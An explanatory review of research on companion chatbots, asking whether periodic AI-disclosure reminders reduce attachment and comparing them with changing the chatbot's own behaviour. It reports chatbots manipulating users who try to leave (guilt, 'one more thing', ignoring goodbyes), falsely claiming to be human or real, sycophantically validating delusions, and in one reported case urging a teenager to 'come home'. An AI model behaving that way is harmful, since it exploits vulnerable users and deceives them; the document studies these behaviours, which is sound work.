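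In one of these studies, the gap in perceived empathy was 0.34 standard deviations. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study with a newer AI model and 272 people and found a gap of 0.47, so the label effect has appeared with at least two models. For medical advice, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a gap of 0.27. Advice attributed to a human and an AI together seemed no more empathic than advice attributed to an AI alone.

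A reminder is unlikely to have an effect this large on companion chatbot users. These studies compared an AI label with a human label, but Replika users don't think a human is typing.

### Closeness and confiding

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an experiment on attachment. Students at German universities swapped answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner for about 15 minutes. The researchers prepared the partner's answers in advance, taking some from real people and some from an AI playing fictional students. They told participants that the partner was a human or an AI, regardless of which it really was.

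Participants then rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which overlapped to different degrees. The average was 4.17 among those who thought their partner was human and 3.72 among those who thought it was an AI, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Closeness still grew by about one point when people thought they were talking to an AI, compared with 1.2 points when they thought the partner was human. This implies that more than half of the final gap existed before the personal questions began. The label seems to have reduced people's initial closeness more than it slowed the growth afterwards, which is discouraging for reminders aimed at users who are already attached.

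The label did not significantly change how much people confided, measured by the share of their words about themselves, their emotions and other people. People wrote less to a partner they thought was an AI, averaging 182 words instead of 198. In an earlier experiment that *Third-party evaluators* describes, people who opened up emotionally in a 25-minute conversation benefited whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI. Neither result suggests that an AI label would do much to stop people from sharing secrets with a chatbot.

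### Support that people chose and support they were given

People who know they are talking to an AI can still differ considerably in how they experience it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for a five-minute text chat, regardless of that choice, and told everyone which kind of partner they had.

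About two-thirds of people chose the AI, mostly those who expected it to be less judgemental. Two of the experiments included a chat, with 944 people in the final analysis. People who chose an AI and got one rated their conversation higher than people who talked to a human rated theirs. Those who wanted a human but got an AI generally rated the conversation no better than a human one, although they were somewhat more satisfied. The AI's replies to both groups scored equally on an automated measure of empathy, so the difference probably lay in how people received them.

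Most people choose AI in some such studies, but *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports the opposite preference. Shi and colleagues point out that participants in that study received a single reply, whereas their own participants faced a conversation with a stranger who might judge them.

The chat also changed people's preferences. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to an AI would choose an AI for a similar conversation, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. The shift towards AI also occurred among people who had originally asked for a human, and full disclosure did not prevent it.

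Shi and colleagues also analysed preferences in Fang and colleagues' four-week trial. The share of participants who would talk to an AI about personal issues rose from 25% to 32%, while the share who would talk to a human fell from 82% to 77%. Willingness to talk to an AI rose from 32% to 43% among people assigned to personal conversations, but hardly changed among those assigned to non-personal ones.

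These are stated preferences, not dependence, and someone who would talk to both an AI and a friend may be doing fine. All the participants also knew they were using ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether reminding them of this would have slowed the shift.

### Would an intent disclosure work for companions?

The intent disclosure in the UK experiment is the most promising kind of notice in this research, because it told people something relevant that they did not know. Most disclosure laws require notice only that the chatbot is an AI. The effect of disclosing intent could be weaker for a companion chatbot, which differs from a political campaigner in several ways.

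Participants in the experiment had a specific claim to resist, whereas a user who reads "this chatbot is designed to keep you subscribed" has no argument to rebut. That user may reasonably reply that a favourite café also tries to keep its customers. Yun and colleagues' participants had mixed reactions when they learned their chatbot's hidden goals.

The campaigner's aim also came from a written prompt that the researchers could quote. A companion might encourage dependence without such an instruction, for instance because its developer trained it on conversations that users rated highly. Publishing its prompt would reveal very little in that case. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that an intent disclosure relies on the company's honesty, and that people may get used to it. They tested the label, the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal the aim together, so it is unclear which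 of these a companion's notice would need to include.

### The missing trial

No known trial has randomly assigned people to see periodic reminders or not and then measured their attachment or dependence over several weeks, although a small or recent one may exist. *CompanionSim* cites evidence that boilerplate chatbot disclaimers often have limited effect in real use, but that evidence does not test repeated reminders on people who are attached. The policy of reminding users every three hours is therefore based on a plausible idea rather than a measured effect.

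The trial should recruit people who already use a companion chatbot for at least half an hour on most days, since paid newcomers may never become attached. It needs four groups:

- **Single notice.** Users learn once, at the beginning, that the chatbot is an AI.
- **Periodic reminder.** Users see that message again every day and after every 30 minutes of use.
- **Neutral pause.** Users see a message at the same times, but it only tells them how long they have been chatting.
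- **Periodic intent disclosure.** Users see a statement, at the same times, of what the company has set the chatbot up to achieve.

Comparing the reminder with the single notice and the neutral pause would show whether repetition helps and whether the message matters or only the interruption. The reminders would appear every 30 minutes, much more often than the laws require, because many users would never see a three-hour reminder during the trial. If the frequent version failed, the three-hour version would be unlikely to work. The trial would have to exclude places where the law already requires repeated reminders for everyone.

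The main outcome should be emotional dependence, measured with a questionnaire outside the app and not just after a reminder. The researchers should also record distress during a planned day without the chatbot, hours of use, time spent with other people, and how much users confide. At the start, they should ask what users believe about the chatbot and how often they forget it is an AI. If disclosure works by correcting or refreshing beliefs, reminders should mainly help users who are mistaken or forgetful.

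Earlier trials of this kind lasted three to five weeks, which may be too short. In Kirk and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), distress at the idea of separation from the chatbot rose by about 1.9 percentage points a week over a month. If that growth stayed steady and reminders halved it, the groups with and without reminders would differ by about 4 points after four weeks and 8 points after eight. Eight weeks would also give people time to start ignoring the reminders, as they might in ordinary life. Another survey a month later could show whether any benefit lasted.

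### How many people would it need?

The number of people needed in each group is roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d², where d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For an effect of 0.2, the calculation is:

2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 392 people per group

Assuming an effect of 0.2 is optimistic, because replacing a human label with an AI label reduced closeness by about 0.25 in the German experiment, and reminding people of something they already know should do less. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would take four times as many people, or 1,568 per group.

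The trial should also be able to show that reminders don't work, if they don't. An equivalence test with bounds of ±0.2 standard deviations needs about 430 people per group for an 80% chance of success if the true effect is zero. Four groups would need about 1,720 people with complete data.

More people would have to enrol, because many would drop out. Guingrich and Graziano could analyse 85% of the people they recruited for their three-week trial, but Shi and colleagues could analyse only 39% of those who enrolled in the four-week one. At those rates, the researchers would need to recruit between about 2,000 and 4,500 people. They should also survey people who stop using the chatbot. If reminders annoyed the most attached users into leaving for another app, the remaining users would look less attached even though nobody had become less attached.

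Even this trial would be too small to show whether reminders prevent rare, serious harm. If 2% of users had a mental-health crisis connected with the chatbot during the trial, and reminders halved that risk, detecting the effect would take about 2,300 people per group. A company with millions of users could run a trial of that size by turning reminders on for a random sample of them.

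## Could reminders make things worse?

Reminders that a chatbot is not human might make some users lonelier or more attached, but nobody has shown that they do. In a February 2026 opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius, who led the study of Replika users' forum posts, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, argued that reminders could have these effects.

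UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the argument that reminders will probably do little for people who chose to talk to a chatbot, since they already know what it is. It also describes three possible harms, any of which could occur without the others. A reminder could encourage people to confide more and so become more attached. It could sadden people who rely on the chatbot for support. In extreme cases, it could feed a wish to leave this reality and join the chatbot.

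### Confiding in something that won't judge

Campos-Castillo argues that people confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge them, tease them or turn the whole school against them. The best support comes from an experiment Gale Lucas and colleagues published in 2014. They had 239 adults talk to an on-screen interviewer, according to Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* Some participants believed a person was controlling the interviewer, while others believed it was fully automated. Those who thought it was automated were less afraid of opening up, worried less about making a good impression and showed sadness more freely, as USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Dr. Gale Lucas’s Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company* (2025) reports.

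Later experiments don't show the same increase in confiding. In *Digital Confessions* (2024), 286 people feared judgement less from a chatbot than from a human, but they trusted it less and described what they revealed as equally intimate. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes a small experiment in which 22 people talked to two identical chatbots. They wrote more to the one introduced as a human called Sam, even though most suspected both were chatbots.

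Lucas's participants may have cared less about whether they were talking to a machine than about whether a hidden person was listening. *Digital Confessions* fits this explanation, because feeling anonymous was the only factor that directly affected how intimately people confided. If so, a reminder would encourage confiding mainly among users who took it to mean their secrets were safe. They would be mistaken, because companion platforms lack the legal confidentiality protections that therapists have, as Campos-Castillo points out in *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026).

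There is better evidence that confiding makes people feel closer. Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to talk about either their feelings or their schedule for the day. Those who talked about their feelings felt warmer towards their partner, who was always human, and the effect was the same whether they believed the partner was a chatbot or a human. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) cites studies that followed users over time, in which bonds with AI deepened as people confided and felt that the AI responded to them.

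Kleinert and colleagues' experiment with German students gave less clear results. Among the 164 students who had the more personal conversations and thought their partner was human, closeness correlated at 0.24 with how much the partner disclosed. It correlated at 0.12 with how much the students themselves disclosed, which was not statistically significant. The sample is too small to show that the two correlations differ, but the personal details a chatbot invents about itself might matter at least as much as the real ones the user shares.

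None of these experiments tested whether a reminder makes people confide more when they already know they are talking to an AI. Lucas changed what people believed about the interviewer, whereas a periodic reminder repeats what most users already believe. The AI label in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment did change people's beliefs, but it reduced closeness and did not change how much they confided. Repeating what users already know therefore seems unlikely to increase attachment by making them confide more.

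### The bittersweet paradox

The claim that reminders sadden people draws on Li and Zhang's *Finding Love in Algorithms*. The study used computational methods on more than 35,000 posts and screenshots from Reddit's Replika forum to find which emotions went with which kinds of interaction. It found that intimate moments with the chatbot were bittersweet. Campos-Castillo explains this as a paradox in which people get real emotional support from a chatbot and are sad because they know it is artificial.

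This evidence is observational and comes from people who chose to post, and the study did not test reminders. It suggests that some users feel comfort and sadness together, but not that a reminder would make them sadder. Li and Zhang also found more fear when the chatbot seemed to show signs of a mind during deep conversations. A reminder might reassure users who feel this fear.

*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of posts about Character.AI, describes a user who found it upsetting to know that the chatbot was artificial. But the chatbot had claimed to be "real", which made the user want it to be, so the false claim contributed to the distress.

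Laestadius also told Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, that Replika users were especially distressed when the chatbot behaved erratically and broke the illusion, and that some described feeling suicidal. Similarly, Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality.

In both cases the companion itself changed. A banner above the conversation doesn't change the companion, so it may well hurt less. A reminder from the companion itself is more like the events these users described, because an affectionate character suddenly starts using formal, legalistic language.

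Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius (2026), in *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction*, use affect control theory to explain why it might be distressing when a chatbot exchanges romantic messages and then immediately announces that it is an AI. Researchers who use the theory survey people about how good, powerful and lively they consider labels such as "girlfriend" or "AI". They then use equations to estimate how far an event departs from what people would expect, given those ratings. The chatbot's switch may produce a large mismatch, at least for users who are uncomfortable with the idea of romance with an AI. The theory holds that people feel compelled to reduce such a mismatch, sometimes in harmful ways.

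This is only a prediction. It also suggests that the effect will vary, since someone who already speaks fondly of an "AI girlfriend" has combined the two labels and may not mind hearing "AI" again. To test it, researchers would need to measure users' mood before and after a reminder and check whether any sadness lasted.

### The wish to join a chatbot

The most serious claim rests on individual cases. Campos-Castillo says that a young person who died by suicide had said in a final message that they wanted to join the chatbot. In an article on sociology, she and her colleagues discuss Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had a romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. They infer that he already knew it was an AI, and suggest that knowing this may have contributed to a wish to leave the real world and be with it.

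Another possible explanation is that the chatbot itself encouraged the idea of joining it, and a reminder may not have played any part. Axios' *Florida mom sues Character.AI over her teen son's death* (2024) reports that, according to his mother's lawsuit, the chatbot had urged him to "come home" to it.

Campos-Castillo also mentions *Washington Post* coverage of two teenagers who died, both of whom had written about moving to an alternate reality. Some online communities promote this idea and treat chatbots as a tool for it. She leaves open whether the communities drew the teenagers into risky chatbot use, or whether stress and mental-health problems led them to both the communities and the risky use.

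Suicide rarely has a single cause, and a few cases known from lawsuits and news reports aren't enough to tell the possible causes apart. Setzer's case suggests that knowing a companion is artificial does not reliably protect a vulnerable person, but it doesn't show that reminders raise the risk. To show that, researchers would need to know which reminders people saw before a crisis and how they responded.

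Laestadius says such data are hard to get, because researchers can't easily reproduce an emotional crisis in a laboratory or get ethical approval to try. The chatbot companies have the records, and she would like them to share these with researchers and commit in advance to publishing the findings, whatever they are.

### Can a reminder be both useless and harmful?

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument may seem inconsistent. If a reminder doesn't loosen users' attachment because they already know that the chatbot is an AI, why would it upset them?

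Reminding users that an AI is not a person could bring a painful fact to mind without weakening their bond with it. Similarly, a widow knows that her husband is dead, but a letter addressed to him can still upset her, and it won't make her love him less.

A reminder that upsets people could also affect how attached they are to the chatbot. Some users might feel worse that evening but rely on the chatbot less the following month. Nobody has run a direct trial of periodic reminders, so researchers don't know whether this happens. A trial would need to measure both distress and dependence to find out.

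### Who might still benefit

There seems to be no published reply to the article. An expert panel of the American Psychological Association has taken a different view and encourages developers to build in notifications, according to Kokal's interview. The article is an opinion piece that combines studies of other questions and tests no reminders, which is a good reason not to treat the harm as established. But the laws lack direct evidence too.

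The argument also applies mainly to people who know they are talking to a chatbot. Laestadius limits her scepticism to "users who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation". That excludes anyone who believes a chatbot's claim to be human, which several of those Phillips tested made. It may also exclude very young children, who might not understand the difference between a chatbot and a person. Although she and Campos-Castillo object to indiscriminate reminders, Laestadius says that a chatbot should never lie about what it is and that the law should prohibit such lies.

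Honesty can also justify disclosure that does nothing to reduce attachment. People deciding whether to tell a chatbot about an affair or an illness are entitled to know that it is a company's software. This is a strong reason to give a clear notice at the start and a truthful answer whenever a user asks, but a weaker reason to repeat the notice every three hours to someone who has understood it, particularly if repetition turns out to cause distress.

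### Reminders and delusions

Users with delusions are a harder case. Psychiatric writers broadly agree that a chatbot should not endorse a delusion. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* calls such validation clinically inappropriate, and *AI psychosis is not a new threat* criticises current models for agreeing with users rather than testing their beliefs against reality. But the evidence on chatbots and psychosis is thin. Six of the scoping review's seven articles on the subject were conceptual. The seventh used simulated users and found that chatbots were especially likely to reinforce delusions expressed subtly.

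Refusing to endorse a belief is different from bluntly contradicting it. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, a guide for clinicians, suggests asking open questions, such as whether AI has responded to the patient's beliefs differently from other people. This lets the patient make the comparison and the clinician follow up on the answer, which a standard notice can't do.

A notice may also do little to change the conversation around it. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* explains that a model bases its replies on the recent conversation, so as a user adds delusional claims, the replies shift to fit them. A banner that the app shows outside the conversation won't change the model's next reply. For these users, a reminder is at best a small part of the response. The same review recommends training chatbots to recognise delusions as they form and to disrupt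 them. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* adds that chatbots should help users stay grounded and prompt them to seek human help.

### When to show a reminder and what to say

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find out when companies should send reminders and when they should pause them, but do not propose a particular wording or interval. They expect reminders to be less harmful in less emotional conversations. Some current rules conflict with this by focusing reminders on the people they may hurt most. China requires a pop-up for users who show signs of excessive dependence, and the European Commission considers repeated reminders more necessary when users are in distress.

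The wording of a reminder also matters. Campos-Castillo describes New York's notice as telling users that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but the law as enacted requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human. This shorter message seems less likely to hurt someone who feels that the chatbot cares. It also does less to challenge that feeling because, as Laestadius notes, people can know that something isn't human and still sense that it is "a bit sentient".

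Campos-Castillo and colleagues suggest gradually changing a chatbot's role from girlfriend to friend, then to personal assistant, and finally to AI. This might avoid a shock, but a user could experience it as a slow rejection. The grief that Boles describes after personality updates is a reason to test it carefully. Campos-Castillo and colleagues also make a less risky suggestion, that the chatbot should help users make friends or find local groups, because they argue that people depend more on a chatbot when they have fewer alternatives. Namvarpour and colleagues similarly recommend replies that are warm and suit the context but stay honest about what the chatbot is.

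Daniel is a hypothetical 15-year-old in Washington state, where minors will get a reminder every hour from January 2027. He opens a companion app for help with his algebra. An hour later, while he is factoring an equation, he sees a notice that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human. He barely looks up and, at most, checks the answer.

Suppose a student tells a chatbot that nobody at school has spoken to him all week and that it is the only one who listens. A reminder then appears that the chatbot is not a person. He might conclude that nobody is listening after all, or he might feel safer confiding in something that can't gossip. The reminder might also interrupt his growing attachment, as supporters of reminders hope. No study shows which reaction is most likely.

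A better message at nine might be: "I'm an AI, so I can't keep you company at lunch. Is there someone you'd like to tell about this week? I can help you write to them." This is just as honest and gives him something to do next. If he seemed to be in danger, the chatbot should direct him to crisis support immediately, whether or not a reminder was due.

The company could instead delay the reminder until Daniel is talking about something less painful. But if he is upset every evening, he might hardly ever see one.

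## Does changing how the chatbot behaves do more than a reminder?

Companies can also try to limit attachment by changing the chatbot, for example by making it less affectionate or stopping it from pleading with users who want to leave. In a month-long trial, people became somewhat more attached to a chatbot that sought a relationship than to one that avoided one. No comparable trial has tested reminders, so nobody knows which approach works better.

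### Five strengths of relationship-seeking behaviour

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and acted as if it wanted a relationship. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional subjects or debated UK policy, and whether the chatbot could draw on summaries of earlier conversations.

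All five versions used the same language model, Llama 3.1, and differed only in a *steering vector*. Each layer of a language model produces long lists of numbers as it processes text, and later layers use them to choose the next word. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to one layer's output to change the replies in a particular way. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship and the other avoiding it.

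The five strengths were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0, the model behaved as usual. At 1, the researchers added the whole vector, and the model's replies included simulated emotion, personal disclosures and claims of lived experience. At −1, they subtracted it, and the replies became impersonal.

Written instructions can have a similar effect, but users can get a model to stop following them. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than 0.25 points for the steered model.

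The vector also changed how much the model flattered and agreed with people. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of strengths than the trial used. Some of the trial's effects may therefore come from agreement rather than warmth.

### What four weeks of a friendlier chatbot did

The table compares people who used the two relationship-seeking versions with people who used the two relationship-avoiding ones. All outcomes are on scales from 0 to 100.

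| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI and connected to it | +10.3 |
| Finding the AI engaging | +7.4 |
| Separation distress (sadness that the week's conversations were over) | +6.0 |
| Expecting to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Believing that AI is actually conscious | +4.9 |
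| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Feeling comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 |

Every difference except the one in helpfulness was statistically significant. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so these differences are good evidence that a chatbot's behaviour affects attachment, whereas most research on attached users is only correlational.

The effect on attachment was modest, though. The 6-point difference in separation distress is between the warm and cold versions, so a company that made an unmodified chatbot colder should expect a smaller reduction. Separation distress also rose over the month among people with the cold versions, mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access.

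The friendlier versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The estimates were precise enough that an effect larger than about 0.1 standard deviations on either is unlikely. People felt slightly better just after talking to a friendlier version, but this benefit shrank over the month.

People who discussed emotional subjects scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who debated policy, about three times the effect of relationship-seeking behaviour. Their emotional health was also very slightly worse at the end (by 0.06 standard deviations). Making the chatbot less relationship-seeking may therefore do little to reduce reliance if people keep talking to it about their troubles. Access to earlier conversations mostly made no difference.

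### Moderate warmth had the largest effect

People found the chatbot most engaging, and became most attached to it, when the strength of the behaviour was 0.5. At 1, they liked it less and were less attached. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that shows excessive emotion or claims lived experience may similarly put people off.

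A regulation that removed only the most extreme behaviour could therefore make some chatbots more appealing. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour was increasing. The median model from 2025 matched a strength of about 0.28, more than halfway from the neutral setting to the peak. A company starting there would probably have to make its chatbot less relationship-seeking to reduce attachment. But the trial tested only five settings, so it could not locate the peak exactly.

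### Wanting the chatbot more while liking it less

Addiction research distinguishes liking something from wanting it. A gambler may enjoy the casino less each month and still feel a stronger pull to go. Kirk and colleagues looked for a similar pattern by measuring whether each participant's liking (how engaging and likeable they found the chatbot) and wanting (their separation distress) rose or fell over the month.

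| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.0% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signals of "dependency formation". This is not a diagnosis, because the main classification did not require loss of control, neglect of other people or any other harm. It also used only the direction of each change, so someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone in real difficulty.

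The 23% figure is also less alarming than it sounds. Wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% of people (0.68 × 0.41) would show both by chance. It is more informative to ask whether the pattern was more common among people who had a friendlier chatbot.

It was, and the researchers expressed the difference as a number needed to harm. This is the number of people who would have to be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected, and it equals 1 divided by the difference in risk. For relationship-seeking behaviour the number was 23, so the difference in risk was:

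1 ÷ 23 = 0.043, or about 43 extra people per 1,000

The reported odds ratio implies that about 210 in every 1,000 people who used a cold version showed the pattern, compared with 250 in every 1,000 who used a warm version.

For people who had both a warm version and emotional conversations, compared with people who had a cold version and policy debates, the number needed to harm was 11:

1 ÷ 11 = 0.091, or about 91 extra people per 1,000

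That is an increase from roughly 180 to 270 per 1,000. The increase overstates what a company could achieve by changing only the chatbot's manner, because the topic of conversation also differs in the comparison. A user who wants to talk about her divorce won't start debating tax policy just because the chatbot has become more formal.

Both estimates are uncertain. The researchers tested only for an increase, and under a stricter two-sided test the result for relationship-seeking behaviour alone is borderline. The range estimated from its p-value suggests that the true figure could be from almost no extra people to nearly 90 per 1,000. The combined result is stronger evidence of an increase, with a range of roughly 30 to 150 per 1,000.

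### One conversation or a month of them

In a second study by Kirk and colleagues, 1,506 people had a single session with the chatbot and answered a survey about a month later. Friendlier versions had no significant effect on participants' belief that AI is conscious or their interest in future AI companionship, which suggests that changing either takes repeated contact.

Comparisons between the two studies are weaker evidence, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other and the two groups may have differed in other ways. At the end of each study, participants learned that the chatbot's servers would shut down and could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye. Among people who had used the chatbot for a month, 44% chose to, and the odds of doing so were about twice those among people who had used it once.

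The trial's only behavioural measure of attachment, whether people said goodbye to the chatbot, also complicates the main result. People were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones. They said goodbye most often to moderately warm versions, but also fairly often to the coldest. Some may have said goodbye out of politeness rather than attachment.

### Removing humanlike language

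Most companies will not use steering vectors to make their chatbots less humanlike, but they can edit the chatbots' replies or retrain them to use different wording. For *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) asked 350 Americans to rewrite chatbot replies to make them less humanlike. Participants deleted apologies, offers of help, questions about the user's feelings and phrases such as "I think". From these edits and earlier papers, the researchers identified 28 types of change, 13 of which the earlier papers had not mentioned.

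The rewrites also show how hard it is to write a rule for making a chatbot sound less human. One participant replaced a chatbot's claim to have been a teenager from 2008 to 2012 with a claim to have been "a young AI", which still implies a kind of childhood. Some participants removed expressions of doubt because they thought only a mind can doubt, while others added them so that the chatbot would not seem to hold firm opinions.

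It is unclear how many of these edits work. Of the 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to chatbots' wording, only five tested whether the changes reduced anthropomorphism. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether their participants' edits made readers less attached.

Experiments on chatbots' wording have had mixed results. In one, described in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a chatbot that called itself "I" seemed no more human overall than one that called itself "the system". In another, expressions of shared feeling made a chatbot seem more human when it identified itself as a chatbot, but not when it had a human name. Telling people they are talking to a chatbot evidently does not cancel the effect of emotional language.

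The chatbot's overall manner may matter more than its pronouns. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people talk to chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth and cognitive empathy (showing an understanding of what someone feels) both predicted how human a chatbot seemed and how close people felt to it. Competence predicted closeness but not how human the chatbot seemed, so a company might be able to make a chatbot less humanlike without making it less capable.

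In three experiments with 100 people each, *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* found that participants felt more connected to versions of a chatbot that mimicked their own psychological traits, even though they knew they were writing to an AI.

Companies can test for some of this behaviour before release. *CoMPASS* (2026) is a benchmark in which a language model plays a user who grows steadily more attached to a chatbot, from appreciating it to treating it as one of the most important relationships in their life. It measures how far the chatbot encourages this attachment. A good score would show that the chatbot does little to encourage attachment, but not that real users become less attached to it.

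### Letting people leave

A chatbot can also make a conversation harder or easier to end. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps responded to goodbyes. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, chatted briefly and then said it was leaving. The researchers judged a reply manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss or ignored the goodbye.

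| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app. The average across all six apps was 31%. Flourish's result shows that a companion app can operate without such replies.

The researchers then tested these replies on 1,161 adults, who talked to an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When Jessie replied that it wanted "to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages. A needy reply, in which Jessie claimed to exist solely for the user, kept people for 42 seconds.

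Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger led people to write more in response to all the manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among a sample of participants who wrote back, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it.

Market pressure may not stop companies from using the most effective tactic. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read one of these farewells and rated the company behind it. Needy and controlling messages made them more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it publicly, but the "one more thing" message was no worse than a neutral farewell on either measure.

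Replacing manipulative farewells with neutral ones should therefore let people leave sooner, but the experiments did not measure attachment or dependence. Many conversations also end without a goodbye; in the three sets that De Freitas and colleagues examined, only 12% to 23% of conversations contained one. The experiments may also underestimate the role of guilt. Guilt did not explain why these participants stayed, but they had chatted with Jessie for only 15 minutes, whereas some long-term Replika users have described feeling guilty for neglecting their chatbot.

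Even without evidence about attachment, there is a good case for ending these tactics, because a person who says goodbye has clearly decided to end the conversation and the company can respect that decision.

### Planned endings

Some relationships with chatbots end because the company changes or closes the service. *"Death" of a Chatbot* analysed posts about such losses in five Reddit communities. People who ended the relationship themselves tended to show more closure. Those who thought a change might be reversible could get stuck trying to restore the companion they remembered.

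The researchers propose that companies plan for endings. One of their prototypes is a companion in the shape of a cloud, with a limited lifespan that users know about from the start. Others keep role-play clearly fictional or help people practise skills they can use with friends. (The finding that thinking about a loved one made gadgets seem less human gives a little support to the idea of directing users towards other people.)

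The researchers did not test whether their prototypes reduced grief, and no major platform had a deliberate ending at the time. The finding about closure may also be misleading, because people who choose to leave may already be ready to go. A planned ending imposed by the company could feel more like abandonment, even if the user agreed to it months earlier.

### What users who value warmth would lose

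Most participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial would have lost little by using a colder chatbot. In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because they found the warm versions less engaging than before and the cold ones more so. They found both equally helpful throughout.

*HumT DumT* (2025) also suggests that many people would not miss humanlike language. It analysed more than 400,000 examples from datasets on people's preferences and use of chatbots, and found users tended to prefer less humanlike replies. Some considered phrases like "happy to help" a waste of words. The researchers also trained a model to use a less humanlike tone without making it perform worse. But many of the people who rewrote replies for Cheng and colleagues found humanlike ones easier and more natural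 to deal with, though many also worried about deception and dependence.

Most of these participants had not sought out a companion. Ruth, the widowed bookkeeper, talks to her chatbot because it is good company, and an impersonal version would be of little use to her. Kirk and colleagues' finding that warmth brought no lasting benefit may not apply to her either, because it is an average for the general public after a month of short, paid conversations. The same trial did not find that warmth harmed wellbeing.

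Suddenly making a chatbot colder could hurt people who are already attached to it, since some users grieve when an update changes their companion. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who had a companion for more than a year, then felt rejected and gave it up after an update made it colder. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, about 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

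Making a chatbot less relationship-seeking for new users would probably be safer than withdrawing affection from existing ones. Companies could also remove the most harmful behaviour first. For example, a chatbot can remember that a user's sister is ill and ask after her kindly without claiming to have been lonely. The steering vector changed simulated emotion, humour, confiding and interest in the user all at once, so it is untested whether removing only some of these would reduce dependence while keeping what people value.

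### Why the results can't be compared with those on reminders

The 6-point effect on separation distress is hard to compare with the result of the UK persuasion experiment, in which an AI label barely changed warmth towards a chatbot. That experiment measured warmth after one short chat, whereas Kirk and colleagues measured sadness at the end of each week's conversations over a month.

The comparison groups also differed. The persuasion experiment added a label to an otherwise identical chatbot, whereas the 6-point effect is the difference between deliberately warm and deliberately cold versions. Kirk and colleagues' participants all knew they were talking to an AI, so the trial shows that a chatbot's behaviour can affect attachment despite that knowledge, but it can't show whether a reminder would have reduced attachment.

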